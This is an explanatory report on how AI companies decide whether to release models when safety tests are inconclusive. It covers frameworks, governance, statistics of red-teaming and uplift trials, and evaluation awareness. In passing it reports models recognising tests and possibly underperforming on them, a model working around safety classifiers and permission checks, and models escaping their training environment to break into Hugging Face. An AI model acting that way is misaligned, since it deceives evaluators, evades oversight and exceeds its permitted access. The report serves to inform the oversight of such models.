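# How AI companies decide whether to release a model when safety tests are inconclusive

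## What a release decision is and why safety results are often unclear

A release decision, or go/no-go decision, is an AI company's choice to release a newly trained model, release it under conditions, test it further or withhold it. Frontier AI companies base this choice partly on safety tests, and the results are often unclear. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.1. The company had tested whether the model could substitute for the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, and concluded that it could not. Anthropic wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026), a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, that it held this judgment "with some uncertainty". It released the model with safeguards that restrict advanced biology work.

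### From a trained model to a decision

Anthropic and OpenAI each follow a safety framework, a public policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). It wrote the second to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The frameworks differ in detail but have much the same stages.

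Capability tests come first and begin before training ends. Developers save copies of the model at several points and test them. Some of these copies have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model covered by its framework and sets in advance the scores that would indicate possible danger. If it needs more evidence, it uses slower methods, such as laboratory studies or red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Some of this work measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it.

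The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, which is a description of the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is met by a model that gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. No test measures this directly, so someone has to judge whether a set of scores amounts to the ability described. Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. From these and other results, Anthropic concluded only that the model "may cross" its lower weapons threshold, which concerns help with known weapons.

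The company then chooses safeguards, which are measures that reduce the harm a model can do. They include refusals, classifiers (programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones), monitoring, limits on access, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI lists the ways severe harm could occur in the planned release, matches safeguards to each, and decides how to measure whether each safeguard works.

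Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. OpenAI estimates it from the scale and probability of the harm and the strength of the safeguards, then adds a safety margin. Companies usually describe the result in words. For example, Anthropic concluded that the risk of people with basic training using Mythos 5.1 to make known weapons was "low, but still not negligible".

The decision itself has four possible outcomes:

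- release;
- conditional release, with limits on audience, function, safeguards or time;
- more testing;
- refusal.

In September, Anthropic chose conditional release, making Fable 5.1 available to the general public and letting vetted individuals and organisations apply for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company used the same arrangement for the next version in November. Companies' written policies seldom make a refusal to release final. Under OpenAI's rule, a model with too much residual risk stays unreleased unless further safeguards reduce that risk.

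A model can therefore cross a threshold and still be released with strong safeguards, and a model below one may get extra safeguards anyway. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* points out that Anthropic took this second approach with Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, and argues that many real decisions fall in this grey area.

### Six sources of ambiguity

Some results are unclear because tests of dangerous abilities are slow and expensive, so companies run too few trials. In one test, Mythos 5.1 had to predict how RNA sequences would score on an undisclosed measurement. Anthropic ran the test eight times and compared the results with those of 57 human specialists. The model's average beat the 90th percentile of the specialists, and one of the eight runs beat the best specialist. One success in eight is compatible with the model beating the best specialist in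 anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 50 per cent of runs.

A second difficulty is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Users keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, so OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the independent evaluator METR in which differences in elicitation changed the results on certain tasks much more than differences between model versions did. The RNA test may also have understated the model's ability. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment that agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusion, notes that the model was limited to one million tokens (the units of text it processes), worth about $50, and estimates that the human participants had two to ten times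 the resources. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much a higher limit would have raised the scores. But when the company gave the model more time, twice the tokens and eight graded earlier attempts to learn from, its scores rose on every measure.

Testers also cannot ask anyone to build a weapon, so they use proxies, which measure something close to the dangerous ability. In one such test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, a model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and evade DNA suppliers' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one virus out of ten. Anthropic doubts that this means much, because the automatic grading may reject designs that would work and accept designs that would not, and it intends to drop the test. The company had similar trouble testing for political influence campaigns. A version of the model without safeguards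 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but the targets were simulated people and the test had little room to register higher scores. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive.

Rule-out tests cause a different problem. A low score shows that a model is below a threshold, but a high score leaves it unclear whether the model has reached it. Similarly, someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but swimming a length doesn't show that a person could swim the Channel. OpenAI says in its framework that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

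Anthropic has a threshold for models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had roughly reached the test scores below which Anthropic could easily have ruled this out. The critique *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that on one task, an experimental set-up made a program 427 times faster, while the task's threshold was 100. To judge whether the model could do the whole job, Anthropic relied on its impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could. The critique objects that the company had no plan for when only expert judgment is left. The objection is fair, though the survey did address the threshold itself, which the tests only approximated. By September, Anthropic had stopped running these automated tests because recent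 models had passed the best human scores on many of them.

Models can also recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from safety and capability tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. The experiment did not measure whether models consider that they might be in a test without being asked, or whether they change their behaviour if they do.

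Other evidence suggests that models do consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to give a verdict on Opus 4.6's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. A model that makes no such remarks may still be aware of a test. Anthropic decoded the internal activity of an early copy of Mythos 5.1 during a long simulated conversation and found descriptions of a graded exercise, although nothing in the conversation mentioned one. It is hard to know whether this awareness makes a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that nothing real is at stake. It may also do worse than it could on a test of ability, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises as a possible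 explanation for a dip in Opus 4.6's result in a biological uplift trial.

Finally, experts can disagree with one another and with automated tests. Three chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to help from a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0, meaning no help beyond textbooks and a simple web search. An average of these ratings would not reflect any of the three experts' experiences. The automated tests also conflicted with expert ratings. The model matched top specialists on the RNA task, but the biology experts' median rating for uplift was 2. Anthropic considers the automated tests necessary but insufficient and gives the experts' reports considerable weight. *Review of the CB risk determination* criticizes this approach because the conclusion then depends on what may be fewer than ten people. The frameworks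 contain no formula for resolving such conflicts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's biological judgment on the November model but asked what higher number would have changed it.

### Doubt about capability, conduct and safeguards

An unclear result may concern what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether its safeguards work. Decision-makers need to know which of these is in doubt because the remedies differ.

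Developers can reduce doubt about a model's capabilities, up to a point, with longer runs, better tools and more experts. But if every score is a lower bound, more work can raise the estimate and can never establish an upper limit. At some point the developer has to stop and either accept its best judgment or act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Safeguards can make the question less pressing. Anthropic says that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place. The decision then depends more heavily on those safeguards.

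How a model will behave is harder to settle by testing than what it can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes this distinction from a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, observes that proving a model has an ability does little to show when the model will use it. Repeating the same tests adds little if the model can recognise them. Tests can also miss rare behaviour. A model that did something harmful once in a million uses would very probably pass several thousand test runs. Anthropic checked whether its models could deliberately act only rarely, by instructing them to take a certain action 1 per cent of the time. Unless the instructions supplied a source of randomness or a working procedure, Mythos 5.1 never took the action in 4,000 attempts. This result is somewhat reassuring about deliberate rare misbehaviour, but not about harmful behaviour that is rare for other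 reasons.

Developers therefore also look at real use. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. Events can also outweigh test scores. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" after incidents involving its models during cybersecurity tests. If developers still doubt how a model will behave, they can restrict what it can access. OpenAI lists limited permissions and human and AI oversight of the model's actions among the safeguards against a misaligned model.

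Testers check safeguards by trying to get past them, so the result depends on how hard they try. Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak (a technique for defeating safeguards) of critical severity in Fable 5.1. It still set the cybersecurity classifiers with a wide safety margin, which means they block some harmless requests. While a model runs only on computers the developer controls, the developer can keep reducing doubt about its safeguards after release by paying outsiders to report weaknesses, watching for misuse and fixing what fails. Once the weights are public, anyone can run a copy without the classifiers, and the developer cannot take it back.

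## Who decides, and who can stop a release

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes or shares the final decision to release a model. Specialists gather the evidence and advise. Directors and trustees can intervene, but their powers differ considerably between the two companies. These roles matter most when test results are unclear, because the executive can then choose among several readings that fit the evidence, without having to explain why they went against a clear result.

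### OpenAI

OpenAI's staff put the evidence into two reports. The Capabilities Report contains the automated test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report covers the planned safeguards, how well they work and the risk that remains. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company.

After reading the first report, the group can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper research. After reading the second, it can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. It may ask an outside expert for an opinion on the evidence, but it doesn't have to.

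The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind this evidence, its preparedness team, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

The advisory group has no veto. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves all final decisions, including whether to accept residual risk, to the chief executive or a designee. These leaders can also decide without the group's participation, because the group cannot "filibuster". They appoint its members and its chair, and members serve one-year terms. A member who kept advising against launches could lose the seat within a year, although there is no public evidence that this has happened. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a divided group may send the chief executive a single recommendation.

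OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

The strongest check on OpenAI's chief executive is the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company. The committee became an independent oversight body in 2024, when *An update on our safety & security practices* gave it and the full board authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 describes a weaker role for the committee, which can review decisions and demand reports, while the board can reverse decisions.

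The committee's powers are clearer in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which dates from the restructuring of the company's for-profit arm in October 2025. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the company's risk thresholds would permit it. It can therefore stop a release on borderline evidence, without having to show that the model crossed a threshold. OpenAI also agreed to a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

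On safety and security issues, the same agreement requires the for-profit company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The agreement does not extend this duty to executives, who make the first decision.

The committee's independence in practice is less clear. The nonprofit's board appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them, but the two boards have almost the same members. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, found in September that the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. Two recently appointed directors, who joined both boards, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

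California required a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, and Delaware set a similar condition (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). OpenAI had not named one by September, about a month before the deadline. The campaign group also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff. It may have staff that OpenAI has not disclosed, but if it has none, it depends on the executives it oversees for most of its information.

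These roles may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company had found that its Astra model might have reached the highest threshold for cyberattack ability, and unreleased models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. The April 2025 version was still current in September, but it predates the restructuring and so doesn't show the full extent of the committee's power.

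### Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, contains the current rules. They centre on the risk report, a document that presents an argument for how large the overall risk from the company's models is, based on capabilities, threats and safeguards together.

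Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether any release or development plans that depend on it can go ahead.

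They share the report with Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have approved it. The Trust elects directors to the board and has no financial stake in the company. The policy gives neither body an explicit power to reverse the decision. A company's board can ordinarily overrule or replace its chief executive, and the Trust can influence who sits on the board, but both processes are slow compared with a launch.

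The board and the Trust must both approve the risk report in one case, when a decision to go ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. This exception matters because executives under commercial pressure could easily persuade themselves of that argument. However, the approval covers the risk report, not a launch. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months and releases models in between. A model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors gets a separate analysis, but the policy does not specify whether the board and the Trust must approve that analysis when it relies on the same argument.

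In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot block a release. They normally have 30 days to comment after receiving a report, so a model may already be in use by the time they comment.

The Responsible Scaling Officer has an unusual combination of duties. The officer approves releases, makes judgement calls on what the policy means and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The policy does not specify who appoints or can dismiss the officer. Anthropic has added some checks:

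- Staff can report suspected breaches to an executive who does not report to the officer, and at least one board member receives reports about the officer's own conduct.
- At least 200 employees see each risk report without redactions.
- About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

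Other developers have published less about who decides. In the frameworks they issued in 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all leave the decision to people inside the company.

At Google DeepMind, a model that has reached one of the company's capability thresholds can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At Microsoft, the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, accept or reject a written recommendation, which must include, among other things, an argument that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. At Meta, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of shareholder votes, so the board could not easily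 overrule him for long. xAI's framework provides for people responsible for particular risks but sets out no comparable chain of recommendation and approval.

None of these four frameworks contains an equivalent of the OpenAI committee's power to halt a release. The table shows the roles each company has made public.

| Company | Prepares the evidence | Recommends | Decides | Can halt or reverse | Who appoints them |
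|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee; board | Chief executive or a delegate appoints the advisory group; the nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | No standing group; colleagues and some outsiders comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No explicit power, but board and Trust must approve risk reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Trust elects directors; not specified for the officer |
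| Google DeepMind | Company staff | Not specified | Internal governance body | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | Leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Company staff | Staff, in a written recommendation | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

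### What binds the people who decide

A safety framework can limit a chief executive's choices by fixing in advance what must happen if a model proves dangerous. Until February 2026, Anthropic had the best-known commitment of this kind, a promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Since 2024 it had also required a positive argument that a model was far enough from its capability thresholds, so unclear evidence counted against going ahead.

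Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this commitment on 24 February. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so a careful company that paused while others carried on would not necessarily make anyone safer. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

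The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding. For example, every developer of a model that could help well-resourced teams develop new weapons should make a strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights would make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic aims to meet such standards but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

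The policy also requires the company to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. An inconclusive result is now one consideration in that judgement and no longer stops a release by itself.

Chris Painter of the evaluator METR told *Time* magazine that he worried about losing fixed thresholds that could trigger a halt. Without them, he said, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Another objection is that every developer can use Anthropic's argument. If each company continues because the others would, none stops, even if they would all prefer to.

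In the policy's defence, a promise to pause means little if a company would drop it as soon as it became expensive, and readers of the new version can at least see what Anthropic does and does not promise. Anthropic must also acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses significant risks, even if the model adds little to the total risk. The disagreement largely depends on what competitors would do if Anthropic stopped, and Anthropic makes an argument about this in its policy but gives no evidence.

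Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. A chief executive can therefore pause out of caution but is not required to.

OpenAI still has a rule that, in most circumstances, applies regardless of what competitors do. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached a "Critical" threshold.

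On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model to do so. OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra in August, so the rule, or the concern behind it, had some effect. But the campaign group Not For Private Gain pointed out that the company was already planning to release Astra "soon" without having published the updated framework. OpenAI had announced new protections, including isolated testing environments and more monitoring. The group objected that the company was choosing these measures as it needed them, with no earlier standard to measure them against. In that situation, the company decides for itself when it has satisfied a rule meant to restrain it.

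How firmly a framework binds a company depends partly on how the company can change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. OpenAI changes its *Preparedness Framework* through the same process it uses for release decisions. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

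### Requirements that depend on competitors

Both companies have clauses that make their obligations depend on what other developers do. OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements for a High or Critical capability if another developer releases a model with that kind of capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

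These conditions are substantial, but OpenAI judges its own compliance with most of them. Competitors can also affect a decision without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it routinely considers the risk that other companies' released models already pose. A borderline model can look more acceptable if a similar one is already available elsewhere.

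By contrast, Anthropic's clauses add obligations when conditions are favourable. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due to automated research.

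If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so but will not necessarily delay development or release.

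Neither commitment to delay covers the situation between these cases, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in. Developers keep many of their safeguards and most of their unreleased models secret, so "clear evidence" about a competitor may be rare. If the evidence about competitors is as uncertain as the evidence about the model, the commitments are unlikely to require a delay.

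### Vetoes from outside the company

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in 2023 that the board approves either company's release of models above a certain capability level. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Neither the *Preparedness Framework* nor OpenAI's agreement with California includes the board among the bodies that approve a release, and it is unclear whether the board still has a role.

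Governments mostly act after a release. The European Union has the strongest formal power. Developers do not need its approval to launch a general-purpose model, but since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

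OpenAI offers its models in the EU through an Irish subsidiary. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the subsidiary's directors oversee the most serious risks there. OpenAI has not specified whether those directors could keep a model out of the EU after the chief executive had approved it.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives the state no power to approve or block a model. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow their framework. This gives some legal force to rules the companies wrote themselves, such as OpenAI's rule against releasing a model with too much residual risk. But OpenAI decides how much risk is too much, so it would be easier to prove in court that the company skipped a step than that it judged the risk badly.

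OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, but it wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California law. Not For Private Gain criticises the second document as narrower and weaker. That document omits, for example, the commitment to halt development at the Critical threshold, so OpenAI might face no penalty under the law for breaking it.

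New York's legislature went further in 2025, when it passed a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The amended law, which is similar to California's, covers transparency and reporting and takes effect in January 2027.

The US federal government has no general licensing system for AI models. Its experts can test a model before release if the developer agrees. In 2024, OpenAI and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) agreed to research emerging risks together. Voluntary agreements like this give officials information and perhaps some influence, but no power to block a release.

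California can also influence OpenAI, and only OpenAI, through the restructuring agreement. The agreement commits OpenAI to keeping a committee that can stop a release, but it does not let the state's attorney general stop one. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a state court in San Francisco would settle disputes over the agreement. Drug regulators, by contrast, can keep a product off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective.

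### How boards have used their powers

No board or trust is publicly known to have reversed a decision to release an AI model. The closest cases are at OpenAI. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the Safety and Security Committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also led to delays on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes this testimony, Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

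The testimony suggests that the committee has real influence and uses it mostly to delay releases. Delay may be the most useful thing an overseer can do when evidence is inconclusive, because more data might settle the question and a delay hurts the company less than a refusal. Outsiders cannot assess how well the committee used this influence, since OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The testimony also does not show what would happen if the chief executive resisted.

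OpenAI's full board has confronted its chief executive once, when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 in a dispute that was not over a particular release. He returned within five days, after most employees threatened to leave. Directors may remember that episode when they consider blocking a major launch.

Overseers also need to learn of a problem in time. About two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, models it was training exploited their training environment to reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told it about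 the earlier escapes. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

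## How to read a borderline result

A decision-maker with an unclear safety result needs to know how much danger the result fails to rule out, who has to prove what, how bad each possible mistake would be, and whether another test could change the decision. Simple arithmetic helps with each question, although some of the inputs are estimates.

### Zero failures and zero risk

Suppose testers send a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. Its true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure, so the test cannot rule out that rate with 95 per cent confidence. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. With 600 such trials, the limit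 falls to about 0.5 per cent.

The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the failure rate at which n tests would have a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is close to 3/n when p is small.

A low failure rate can still produce many harmful answers when many people use a model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. If a model with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent received a million harmful requests, it would give about 5,000 harmful answers. Testers can also miss failures by running each prompt too few times. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the estimated failure rate was close to zero when researchers sampled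 each prompt only a few times, but it rose with more samples before levelling off.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to public safety tests. A clean run on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, puts an upper limit of 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174, on the model's failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have a 59 per cent chance of a clean run. To keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5 per cent, testers need 299 prompts if they are worried about a failure rate of 1 in 100, and almost 30,000 if they are worried about 1 in 10,000. Kaur concludes that current test sets are large enough for common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

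These figures assume that the trials are independent. But test designers often write several versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur describes a standard, approximate correction for this. If each request has ten versions and the correlation between their results is 0.1, 300 trials count as only about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to about 1.9 per cent.

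Published results often leave out what readers need to make this correction. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The company sampled five responses to each prompt but did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur points out that readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

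Attackers who adapt are a bigger problem for the rule of three. They learn from each refusal and change the next request, so Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one attacker as a single trial. A second trial would require someone else to start without knowing what the first person had learned. Attackers also look for requests that work, and they can reuse and share any they find. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 randomly chosen requests may therefore fail nearly every time against a persistent attacker.

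A failed attack campaign can be strong evidence of safety if the attackers usually break unsafe models but rarely break safe ones. Kaur compares two red teams, using illustrative numbers. The first would break 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed campaign by this team is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test for failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The second would also break 90 per cent of unsafe models, but it would break 85 per cent of safe ones too, so five failed campaigns by that team are weaker evidence than one by the first. Developers can estimate how often a team would break an unsafe model by having it attack a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, almost none publish this rate.

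### Who has to prove what

The same result can support opposite decisions, depending on whether the company has to show that a model is safe or its critics have to show that it is dangerous. In a hypothetical uplift trial, 100 people attempt a laboratory task with ordinary internet access, and another 100 attempt it with both internet access and the model. Twenty people succeed without the model and 30 succeed with it. The company had decided beforehand that doubling the success rate would be dangerous.

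The model raised the success rate by a factor of 1.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of about 0.9 to 2.5. That interval includes values above and below 2, and even no effect, so the decision depends on the company's release rule. The company can release the model if the rule allows any model that the trial has not shown to be dangerous, but not if the rule requires the trial to show that the model is not dangerous.

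The choice of rule also affects how carefully companies test. Under "not shown dangerous", a small and noisy trial makes release easier, because it will seldom give a conclusive result. Companies have a reason to run larger trials under "shown not dangerous". With the same success rates, about 300 people in each group would bring the top of the interval just below 2.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a borderline result from a laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with or without AI models, on tasks that represented the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without AI, which used the internet.

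The trial found no significant difference in its main result, but it could have missed a dangerous one. The interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial did not rule out a doubling. So few people succeeded that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks, though most of these differences could easily have been chance.

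Computer-based tasks gave a much clearer result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices' odds of answering correctly were about four times as high with AI (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study's precision doesn't make it a better guide to physical danger, because participants answered questions and wrote code but did not have to grow cells.

According to *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (2026), pesticide regulators traditionally often treated a failure to find significant harm as evidence of safety, even though a weak study can miss large effects. Revised European guidance on bees from 2023 reverses the burden of proof by using equivalence tests, which require evidence that any harm is smaller than a set limit. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends the same approach for AI uplift studies that find no significant difference.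 It also recommends trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

Someone still has to choose that limit. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models' safety scores with and without scaffolding, software that organises how a model works through a task. It used a limit of 2 percentage points, the smallest difference that the researchers thought could plausibly affect a release decision. Only 4 of 12 comparisons met this standard. One type of scaffolding had a statistically significant effect that was smaller than the limit, so a real difference can be too small to matter.

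An AI company's rules can place the burden of proof differently at different stages. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, low automated scores can be enough to treat a model as below a capability threshold, but a model above one needs evidence that its safeguards are sufficient. How the company reads a borderline capability result therefore affects how much it has to prove about its safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic chose caution when it could not rule out danger after an uplift trial of Claude Opus 4.

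### Comparing the costs of two mistakes

A company can err by releasing a dangerous model or by restricting a safe one. Suppose the first mistake would do 99 times as much harm as the second. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected harm is 99 × p from releasing it and 1 − p from restricting it. The two are equal when p is 1 per cent. Above that level, the company should restrict the model, even if it is probably safe.

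Suppose experts put the probability that a model is dangerous at 10 per cent before testing. The test raises an alarm for 90 per cent of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and passes 80 per cent of safe ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. Ten of the dangerous models and 720 of the safe ones would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 10 in 730 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.4 per cent, which is much lower than the original 10 per cent but still too high for release.

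A second clean result from an independent test lowers the probability to about 0.2 per cent, which makes release the better choice. The same method works when tests disagree.

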